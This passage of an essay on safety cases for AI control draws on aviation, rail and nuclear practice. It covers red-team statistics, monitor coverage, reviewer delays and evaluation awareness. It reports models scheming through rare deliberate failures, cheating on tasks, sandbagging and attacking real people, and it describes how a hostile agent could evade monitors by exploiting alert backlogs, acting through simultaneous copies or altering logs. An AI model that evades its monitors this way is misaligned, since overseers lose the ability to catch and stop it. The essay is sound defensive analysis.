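Feakins and colleagues' own sample argument has a different limitation, which is that it starts from one component, the model. The two "hazardous events" it begins with are both properties of the model: deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The sample covers more of the system's life than most AI safety cases do, but a team that started from the model could easily miss the manager and the queue.

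### Does a hostile agent cover the worst case?

A developer could reply that safeguards that stop a hostile agent should also stop a careless one, so the developer need not list every way an agent might blunder. This is one of the main attractions of control, and it is compatible with STPA. Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, counts intentional losses as well as inadvertent ones, and her definition of a hazard already assumes a worst-case environment.

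The reply is right when the action and the safeguards are fixed. But in the invented company, the safeguards got worse while the agent stayed the same. If a red team had attacked when the monitor was sending 60 alerts a day, a reviewer would have read any alert it triggered the same day. Two weeks after the number of agents doubled, that alert would have gone into a very long queue.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how several safeguards can weaken together. Over some months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all are made under the same pressure to get work done, and all reduce the safety margin. Agents also write more and more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge what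 is normal, so a systematic bias in the agents can become part of the standard for judging them. The paper infers these patterns from public documents and does not establish that they have occurred at any company.

The red team's goals also limit which hazards the test covers. If its task is to smuggle out code, the test won't measure how often an agent deletes a database while tidying up. Clymer and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and a deleted database would normally fall far below it. A hostile agent that wants to avoid attention may also act rarely, while thousands of well-meaning agents can produce a steady stream of minor alerts. These are harmless individually, but together they could delay the reviewer in reaching the serious one.

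A developer would still need the red team after a thorough hazard analysis. The method that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* used to find gradual weakening assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to its monitors. Hazard analysis also depends on judgement, so different analysts would produce different lists of hazards from the same documents. Hazard analysis and red-teaming can inform each other. For example, once the analysis has identified the backlog as a hazard, the red team can attack when there are 200 unread alerts and the reviewer is near the end of a shift.

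## How far test results can support a claim about deployment

If a red team attacks the control measures around a company's agents 400 times and the measures stop every attack, the company can calculate how high the failure rate could be before 400 straight successes would be surprising. It can't conclude that the measures always work, because 400 attacks may be too few to reveal a rare failure.

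### What a clean run can show

Let p be the probability that any one attack succeeds. If p is the same for every attack, and the attacks are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

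p ≈ 3/n

With 400 clean trials the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%, the figure that the imaginary company of Balesni and colleagues accepted for its training-data agent. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as much testing:

| Upper limit to show | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 5% per attempt | 60 attempts |
| 0.75% per attempt | 400 attempts |
| 0.1% per attempt | 3,000 attempts |
| 1 in 10 million per year | 30 million years |
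| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours |

A test with a few successful attacks supports a weaker claim. If 3 attacks out of 400 succeed, the best estimate of the rate is 0.75%, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.9%. The safety case in the example uses the estimate as if it were an upper limit when it claims "at most 0.75%".

That arithmetic combines three rates. The automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, the human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of the attacks it flags, and half of the attacks that get past both fail because the agent makes a mistake. A real company would have to measure each rate separately. It could run thousands of automated trials overnight, but to show that reviewers miss no more than 0.5% of flagged attacks, it would need people to read 600 of them and recognise every one.

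### One attempt or a hundred

A success rate per attempt does not give the risk of a year-long deployment. Suppose a hostile agent makes 100 independent attempts, and the company lets it keep working whatever the monitors find. At 0.75% per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9925^100, or about 53%.

Now suppose the company permanently shuts the agent down the first time it catches the agent attempting an attack. Each attempt has a 98.5% chance of being caught, a 0.75% chance of succeeding, and a 0.75% chance of failing undetected. The agent can try again only if it fails undetected. Even with no limit on attempts, its total chance of success is 0.75% / (1 − 0.0075), which is less than 0.76%.

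So the same test result is compatible with a risk of 53% or of less than 1%, depending on what staff do after an alert. The 0.75% accounts for whether the reviewers recognise an attack, but not for whether anyone then stops the agent.

Staff might get into the habit of dismissing one agent's alerts as false alarms. If q is the chance that they ignore all of them, the total risk is

(1 − q) × 0.75% + q × 53%

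The risk is about 6% if q is 10%, and still about 1.3% if q is 1%. To keep the total below twice the original 0.75%, the company has to get q below roughly 1.4%. By the 3/n rule, showing that would take about 210 realistic drills without a failure, or more than 17 years of monthly drills.

Delay has a similar effect. In the invented company with the overloaded reviewer, a new alert waited two and a half days. An agent that made ten attempts a day would have made 25 by then, with a 17% chance that at least one had succeeded.

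The shutdown also has to reach every copy of the agent. If 100 copies each make one attempt at the same moment, they all finish before anyone reads the first alert, and the chance of a success is back at 53% however quickly staff respond. The company in the example partly addresses this by investigating all the data a caught agent has produced, including data already in use. This can undo an earlier success if the harm is a poisoned dataset, but not if it is a stolen copy of the model's weights.

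### The targets in aviation, rail and nuclear power

Civil aircraft of one type should not have a catastrophic failure in the life of the whole fleet. This requirement is usually expressed as a failure rate of less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they will fly 90 million hours in total, and a failure with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time.

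In European rail signalling, the highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for each function. Britain's nuclear regulator sets targets for the frequency of accidents at a whole site. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, its basic level is one in 100,000 per year and its objective is one in 10 million per year.

These numbers can't be put directly beside the 0.75%, which is the chance of success for an agent already assumed to be hostile. To get a frequency, a developer would have to multiply by the chance that the agent is hostile at all. Take the two sample thresholds for catastrophe mentioned earlier, and suppose that a successful attack would be a catastrophe. To get the risk down to one in 10 million per year, the chance of hostility would have to be below about 1 in 75,000. For the looser threshold of 0.1%, 13%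 would be enough. But a case that relies on control alone sets this chance to 1, and 0.75% is then over seven times too high even for the looser threshold. (Most successful attacks, such as misdirecting a few invoices, would of course be far less serious than that.)

The industrial targets also cover only faults and mistakes, not deliberate attacks. No authority asks an aircraft manufacturer to show that hijackers will succeed less than once in a billion flight hours. Requiring a developer to show 10⁻⁹ against a hostile agent would therefore hold it to a standard that aircraft manufacturers don't have to meet.

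### Why engineers cannot test their way to one in a billion

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. With 1,000 test rigs running continuously, the test would take about 340 years, and one failure would mean starting again with a corrected design.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program's failures become rarer as programmers fix its bugs, did not remove the need for excessive amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They wrote that the dependability society wants from critical software is often near or beyond the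 limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often near or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the 10⁻⁹ requirement had prompted their thinking.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

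For hardware, engineers use failure rates they can measure to calculate rates too low to measure. Suppose a hydraulic pump fails once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can show this by running 100 pumps for about four months. If an aircraft has two pumps and needs only one, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, well below the target. But this holds only if the pumps fail independently. If one failure in a thousand comes from something they share, such as contaminated fluid, both will fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. The case therefore depends heavily on a design that gives the pumps separate fluid, separate power and pipes that run through different parts of the aircraft.

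Software is harder, because copies of a program fail on the same inputs. One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody had justified the assumption that such programs fail independently. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that diversity brings some gain in reliability over a single version, though researchers did not fully agree.

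The same doubt applies when a developer adds a second monitor. If each monitor misses 1% of attacks and the misses are independent, both will miss one attack in 10,000. If the second monitor also misses a third of the attacks that the first one misses, both will miss one in 300. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily have that much overlap in the attacks they miss. A monitor and a permission limit are less likely to fail for the same reason.

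The remaining evidence for critical software is mostly about how people designed and built it. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* advises engineers to design a system from the start so that others can check it, for example by limiting the number of interacting parts that a single reliability model has to cover. Bloomfield and Rushby say that when engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, they should add a guard that they can assure strongly. An AI company can't do much to simplify the agent, but it can build a release system that refuses any change without a completed check, and test that system as ordinary software.

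Evidence about process is also limited, because nobody can say how much reliability a given review or test method adds. Decades of safe flights suggest that aviation's methods work as a whole, but AI developers have no comparable record. They still shouldn't give up on numbers altogether. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, thought that only relatively modest levels of reliability could be justified scientifically. A limit of 0.75% per attempt is modest enough for testing to support, provided that the trials meet the formula's assumptions.

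### Red-team attacks are not random trials

The rule p ≈ 3/n gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure probability p after n trials without a failure. It works when the trials resemble a random sample of what the system will meet in use, which they usually don't. A railway can get close to this for a level crossing by recording trains through every season. A red team has to choose its attacks because nobody has a population of real hostile AI agents to sample from.

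The result also depends heavily on how the red team divides its trials among kinds of attack. Suppose its 400 trials consist of 20 kinds of attack, tried 20 times each, and the control measures stop them all. The 0.75% limit then applies to an attacker who picks among the 20 kinds at random. A sensible attacker would use the most effective kind every time, and 20 clean trials of any one kind only show that its success rate is below about 14%. Showing that every kind is below 0.75% would take 8,000 clean trials, 400 of each kind.

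Repeated trials are also less informative than they look if they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 400 trials are 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. If a monitor understands one of the tasks well, it may catch all 20 attempts for the same reason. A standard correction for this kind of grouping gives the number of independent trials that would be worth about as much:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

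where m is the number of trials per task and r is the correlation between two trials on the same task. With m = 20 and r = 0.5, the 400 trials are worth about 38, and the upper limit rises from 0.75% to roughly 8%. The remedy is to use more tasks, which cost more to build than repetitions do.

Correlation also affects the calculation for deployment, but in the other direction. The 53% figure holds only if the 100 attempts are independent. If one hidden flaw decides all of them, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.75%. But if they do succeed, the agent succeeds all 100 times, and the monitoring gives no sign that anything is wrong.

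### Models that suspect a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in deployment, unlike a relay, which behaves the same way on a test bench as in a signal box. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from its pre-release tests of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

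A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and the thought may not change its behavior. But a developer that wants to know how the model behaves when the thought doesn't arise could count only the other 4% of runs. Out of 400 clean runs, it could use 16, which would put the upper limit at about 17%. It would need 10,000 runs to have 400 it could use. Even those would be a poor sample, because the tasks that look least like tests may also offer the least opportunity for harm.

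The evidence doesn't show that models always behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so a developer can't assume that its test results are the optimistic end of a range. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt's first sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

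In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure shifted the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test may therefore fail it for reasons that wouldn't arise in real use.

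A model that believes nothing is real can also behave much worse. During one of the AI Security Institute's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

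Developers could measure how much, and in which direction, awareness of being tested changes each model's behaviour. Anthropic has done part of this work. Its investigators examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 and judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without that estimate, readers know that the results may be distorted but cannot correct them.

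A model can pass a test without recognising it as one. Balesni and colleagues describe a "rare failure" strategy, in which a scheming model misbehaves at only one good opportunity in 10,000, chosen at random. Such a model would have a 90% chance of passing a test with 1,000 such opportunities, but would misbehave about ten times over 100,000 of them in deployment.

Control evaluations avoid much of this trouble because the red team makes the agent attack in every trial, though the agent may still hold back its best attack. Less obviously, the monitors, which are often language models too, may be more suspicious of a staged attack than of a real one hidden in ordinary work. Reviewers who know a drill is under way may also read more carefully than usual.

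### When a strong red team makes the estimate conservative

Defenders of control evaluations have a good argument that the results can put an upper limit on a real agent's success rate, even though red teams choose their attacks instead of sampling them. However an agent divides its attempts among possible attacks, its average success rate can't be higher than that of the best attack. So if the red team finds the best attack and tries it 400 times without success, 0.75% is an upper limit for any mix of attacks a real agent might favour. A real agent's success rate should be lower, because it would also make mistakes and might not be hostile at all.

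Bridge engineers reason similarly when they test a new bridge with more weight than traffic will ever put on it. They can do this without a random sample of lorries, as long as they know how heavy the heaviest one will be. An AI developer has no equivalent figure. The reply works only if the red team's best attack is at least as good as the agent's (Goal 5 in the GSN outline) and the rest of the test, including the reviewers and the monitors, matches real use. If the agent has a better attack that the red team never tried, another 3,600 trials of the red team's attack would lower the calculated limit to 0.075% without making the company any safer.

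Bloomfield and Rushby list red teaming among the weak forms of assurance, and the AI evidence supports this. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on the strength of the test attacks, and that justifying an estimate as conservative remains an open problem.

A developer could state its result more modestly. Nuclear engineers define a "design basis", the worst conditions in a plant's surroundings that its design must handle, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that the financial sector uses "design basis threats" in a similar way. Following this approach, the developer would report that its control measures withstood a red team with a stated level of skill, amount of time, and access to the agent and monitors. It would then argue separately that the real agent is no stronger than that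 red team. The separate argument is no easier to make, but stating it shows readers that it is needed, which they could easily miss if they saw only "0.75%".

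## Recording assumptions and checking that they still hold

The safety case for the level crossing assumed that no train approaches at more than 100 km/h. If the railway later raises the speed limit above that, every test result in the case is still accurate, but the case no longer holds. A control-based safety case can become invalid in the same way if a team starts running agents outside the monitored system after the control evaluation.

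A GSN diagram can mark such a statement as an assumption, but this doesn't make anyone responsible for it. Rail suppliers, nuclear operators and makers of automated vehicles each have a way to assign that responsibility.

### Conditions that pass from supplier to railway

A signalling supplier turns the assumption into a *safety-related application condition*, a restriction or duty that the user must observe for the safety case to hold. The 2018 edition of EN 50129, which the Dutch standards body NEN (2018) publishes, gives these conditions their own section of the technical safety report. They cover matters such as how to configure the equipment, how to maintain and operate it, and which versions of the software and its data work together. (A new edition came out in May 2026. The main changes that BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026) lists concern testing, tools, cybersecurity and electrical insulation.)

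Suppose the crossing's detector comes from another company, and the detector's safety case holds only if trains run often enough to keep rust off the rails. The crossing supplier may be able to deal with this itself, for example by adding a device that counts wheels. If it doesn't, EN 50129 requires it to repeat the condition in its own safety case. The railway then receives two conditions, one about speed and one about how often trains run. The safety case for the specific crossing has to show that the design fulfils each condition, or that the supplier has correctly passed it to the people who will operate and maintain the crossing. Those people then have to meet any conditions passed to them after handover.

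*Safety-related Application Conditions* (Bitsch and Gough, 2012) explains that conditions become more important when a railway buys its signalling in modules from several suppliers, because each supplier needs a clear limit to its responsibility. The paper also describes a balance between safety and effort. A railway that receives hundreds of conditions could easily overlook one of them, such as the condition about rust.

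An AI company that monitors its own agents is both supplier and user, but it still has assumptions to hand over, because the team that builds a monitor is often not the team that runs the agents. The builders may know that the detection rate they measured holds only if the monitor can read an agent's full written reasoning. If another team switches to a model that gives the monitor only a summary of its reasoning, that rate no longer applies, and the team may not know this.

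### Operating rules on a nuclear site

Under Condition 23 of a British nuclear site licence, a limit that the safety case depends on becomes an operating rule. In its guidance on deriving these limits, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says it wants its inspectors to look at how the limits reflect the safety case's assumptions. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, revised in August 2026, describes how to write a good rule and check it.

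A rule sets a limit, such as the maximum number of cans in a plutonium glovebox. The procedure for moving cans in and out is a separate instruction to staff. The limit should be on something operators can readily measure. A reactor's safety case may depend on the heat flux at the surface of the fuel, but the rule should limit a pressure or a temperature if possible. If nobody can measure the important quantity directly, the safety case has to justify a substitute and define exactly how the two are related.

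The rule also needs a margin for errors and delays in measurement. Suppose a safety case holds up to 350°C, the thermometer may be wrong by 5 degrees, and staff check it every hour, during which the temperature can rise by 10 degrees. The rule must therefore set a limit of 335°C or lower. If the limit were 350°C, the plant could exceed that temperature while its recorded readings stayed within the limit.

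For each rule, the operator has to set out who is responsible, how often they check, what counts as a pass and what they record. Staff might check temperatures hourly and check whether equipment is available at each change of shift. People who did not make the records then evaluate them. If the plant breaches a rule, the operator has to act promptly, investigate, notify ONR where the licence requires it, and take the breach into account in the safety case.

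Under ONR's guide, where a safety case relies on people, the rules should also cover staffing levels, so an AI company could have a separate rule for the number of reviewers on call. ONR also tells inspectors to look out for "temporary" rules that have been in place for a long time. At an AI company, the equivalent would be an agent that received extra permissions for one urgent project and still has them a year later.

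### Measurements that show a claim has become false

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition in which an indicator consists of a measurement, a threshold and the claim in the safety case they apply to. For example, a safety case might claim that a driverless car comes within a metre of a cyclist no more than once in 10,000 passes. The maker counts the close passes across its fleet, and if the rate is higher than that, the claim is false. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends attaching indicators to assumptions as well, partly because they can reveal situations that nobody considered when writing the case.

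A *lagging* indicator counts things that have already gone wrong, such as collisions. A *leading* indicator gives a warning beforehand, such as a car's emergency systems activating more often than expected. UL 4600 does not let a maker rely on lagging indicators alone. Leading indicators matter even more for a control-based case, because the first successful attack could do permanent damage.

The maker must also respond when an indicator crosses its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses such as lowering the vehicles' speed, keeping them out of certain areas, or even grounding the whole fleet. The maker may also have to correct the software and the safety case.

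An indicator that crosses its threshold shows that the claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. A large safety case also contains more claims than anyone can measure. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If an accident happens and no lower-level indicator gave a warning, the maker needs better indicators.

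In AI control, a hostile agent that knows what the company measures would also have every reason to keep the numbers looking normal.

### The four seconds allowed to a 737 MAX pilot

MCAS, the flight control software involved in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and it assumed the pilots would notice and correct the movement.

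The calculation is in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which reports the findings of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. FAA guidance on flight tests often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot should easily overcome. Boeing graded the hazard as "major", two levels below catastrophic, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the accident investigators at the NTSB.

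The four seconds came from instructions to test pilots, who know which fault is coming and deliberately wait before responding. JATR found no studies supporting the figure. The three-second part dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second.

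Boeing also had its own evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took about 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this; no rule required it to do so. CBS News reported that the result appeared in six internal reports over several years.

Boeing had designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, but then extended it to low speeds and gave it more authority over the aircraft. JATR's chairman wrote that it went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". After a revision in March 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same grade. But the simulator tests that NTSB reviewed reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. They left out the faulty sensor reading that could cause it, which would also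 have set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the accidents had to recognise several problems at once.

JATR found that nobody had adequately reviewed, updated or validated the design assumptions as MCAS changed. FAA staff received the information in fragments, spread across groups that were not in contact with one another. The safety assessment relied on pilots to correct MCAS, but their manual did not mention it. An early draft had described the function, but the description was removed before certification, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully understand MCAS and could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

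On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The first activation lasted 10 seconds, whereas Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four. MCAS later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people. The three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

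An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019. Its draft report implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction time were faulty, but the report was unfinished when the second aircraft crashed, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The draft also found that Boeing had complied with all the certification requirements.

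Boeing had stated its assumptions about pilots, but that was not enough. If the four-second reaction time had been a safety performance indicator, the 2012 test would have crossed the threshold five years before the FAA certified the aircraft, and someone would have had to respond. If it had been an application condition, Boeing would have had to tell airlines that the safety case depended on their pilots reacting that fast, and an airline could have replied that its pilots didn't know MCAS existed.

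### Four assumptions behind a control-based case

A reviewer who watches AI agents has much the same role as the pilot in Boeing's assessment. The safety case relies on a person to recognise a rare event among many other alerts and stop it in time.

The reviewer's time limit should depend on how quickly an attack could do permanent damage. Suppose the fastest attack in a control evaluation does permanent damage two hours after the agent's first suspicious action. If the monitor takes 10 minutes to raise an alert and a shutdown takes 5 minutes to reach every copy of the agent, the reviewer has 105 minutes. A company that wanted a safety margin, as on a nuclear site, might set the limit at 60 minutes.

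The table applies the same approach to four assumptions of a control-based case at an invented company. The thresholds are only examples.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitors cover all agent activity | Agent sessions in the computing records with no matching monitoring record, checked hourly | One session | Head of computing infrastructure | Cut off the session and search for others like it |
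| The red team is at least as capable as the agent | Scores of the red team and each new agent on the same private set of attack tasks | Agent within 10 percentage points of the red team | Head of evaluations, who does not run the red team | Restrict the new agent until a stronger red team has repeated the control evaluation |
| Reviewers act on alerts in time | Minutes from alert to the reviewer's order to stop, in real cases and weekly surprise drills | 60 minutes in any one case | Manager of the on-call reviewers | Pause low-priority agents and add reviewers |
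| The agent cannot alter its monitoring | Changes to the monitors, their settings or their logs that no named person approved, and planted test events missing from the logs | One change or one missing event | Head of security | Pause all agents until staff have restored the monitoring |

A threshold of one is strict, but it follows from the wording of the claims. If the claim is that the monitors cover *all* activity, one unmonitored session makes it false. But if staff see the threshold crossed every week, they will start to ignore it. ONR similarly warns against setting reporting thresholds so low that routine variation produces needless reports. The company could instead narrow the claim to agents that can change live software or read confidential data, but it would then have to argue separately that the other agents cannot do serious harm.

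The indicator for the red team is the weakest of the four. The company wants to know whether the agent or the red team would be better at defeating these particular control measures, but a score on a set of attack tasks is only a substitute for that. ONR would expect a clearly defined relationship between the two, and nobody has one. The agent might also do badly on purpose. So a high score for the agent is a good reason to stop relying on the old control evaluation, but a low score gives little reassurance. A reactor's temperature rises gradually, while an AI company's agents can become much more capable on the day it switches to a new model, so the company has to run this comparison before staff get access.

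Drills can mislead in the way Boeing's simulator tests did. If the planted alert is the only one in a drill, the result is weak evidence of how the reviewer would perform on a night with 40 unrelated alerts and a broken server, so the company should run some drills at the busiest times. It also needs many drills, because by the 3/n rule, a year of weekly drills without a failure only shows that reviewers miss the limit less than about 6% of the time.

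The four indicators are also not independent. An agent that can alter the logs can hide both an unmonitored session and its changes to the monitors, and both indicators will look normal. The company should count sessions using a source that no agent can write to, such as the hardware's own usage records.

### What AI developers check at present

In August 2025, METR began its official review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. It sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the list but not the answers, which METR could not publish. The assumptions include:

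- Anthropic did not train the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities under assessment.
- Anthropic has no known reason to think that the model's written reasoning is misleadingly readable or innocent. For example, training did not penalise the model for writing about deception.
- Nobody has seen the model deliberately do badly in tests, at any stage of training, and the monitoring should have detected it.
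- METR's access was good enough to get about the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.

METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one interview by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

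Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that Anthropic was trying to hide anything. It was best placed to know about the pressure but hadn't checked closely enough until METR asked a specific question.

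The checklist is a good way to find out what an argument depends on, and any developer could copy it. But it records answers at one point in time. No assumption on it has a threshold or a named owner, and most of them concern the model and METR's access to it. The checklist does not cover whether reviewers act on alerts in time. METR separately recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because the reliability of a claim to have found no worrying incidents depends on how thorough the search was.

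OpenAI has published something closer to an indicator with a threshold. It expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

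Even if everyone meets both limits, dangerous activity could continue for an hour after the system flags it, on top of however long the system takes to flag it. OpenAI does not explain why an hour is short enough, and that depends on how quickly an agent could do permanent damage. Three teams also share the duty to pause the activity, whereas a nuclear operator has to identify who is responsible for each rule. In the September case of an agent's unauthorised connection, the alert came well within the target, but the job ran for another two and a half hours after a person started looking at it. If the 30-minute rule for pausing applied to that alert, staff exceeded it by about two hours.

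OpenAI disclosed in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, so a safety case that assumed full coverage would have been wrong. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as one it calls Sol, and for all tool use by its Astra models. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in the monitoring's coverage as of July. A developer that relies on monitoring could reasonably publish the number of sessions it did not monitor.

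## Independent review and the power to refuse

METR could question Anthropic about its assumptions because Anthropic had invited it to. The operator of a British nuclear plant can't choose whether to be questioned, and it can't start a new reactor until the regulator agrees. Railways and aircraft manufacturers also need an authority's permission, although the people who examine the evidence often can't refuse permission themselves.

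### Rail assessors and the missing speed restrictions

When a signalling supplier follows EN 50129, an independent safety assessor examines its safety case. The assessor must not have designed, built or tested the system. For significant changes, European law also requires review by an assessment body, an accredited organisation that checks how the railway found and dealt with the hazards. The assessment body has no veto, so a railway that disagrees with part of the body's report may go ahead if it records its reasons. A safety authority then decides whether a new signalling system may enter service.

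These checks missed a flaw in the signalling of the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, where a computer sends speed limits by radio to a screen in the driver's cab. The computer restarted automatically on the evening of 19 October 2017 and did not load the temporary speed restrictions, but the signallers' display wrongly showed that it had. Four trains ran without the restrictions the next morning. One approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people at the crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt. A driver reported a fault with his screen.

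In 2019, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported on a rail line's system for uploading restrictions. European safety standards required an independent check of the upload, and the designer expected signallers to provide it by looking at their display. But the same fault could stop the upload and leave the display showing the restrictions as loaded. Nobody noticed this during design, testing or approval, and the line had been using the system since 2011.

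An assessor with no stake in a project can still adopt the designer's view of it, especially when most of the evidence is the designer's own documents. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on a dashboard that shows every agent session as monitored. If the dashboard counts only the sessions that the monitor knows about, it will show full coverage even when the monitor misses half of all sessions. An outside reviewer who looks only at the dashboard won't find the missing sessions either.

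### Advice and permission on a nuclear site

The operator of a British nuclear site first has a safety case reviewed by its own engineers from outside the team that wrote it. The most important cases then go to a nuclear safety committee, which Condition 13 of the site licence requires. The committee only advises, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell ONR and explain why.

ONR can require its consent before an operator moves from one stage to the next, for instance from construction to commissioning. Under Condition 31 it can also direct an operator to shut down a plant or process, and the operator then needs consent to start it again. ONR reviews cases by sampling and concentrates on the greatest hazards, so it doesn't read every case in equal depth. Operators pay most of its costs through charges, but an operator that dislikes ONR's conclusions can't hire a different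 regulator.

OpenAI's written dissents and its leaders' power to veto training runs serve roughly the same role as the operator's own reviewers and committee, but no regulator provides a further check.

### Aviation's delegated reviewers

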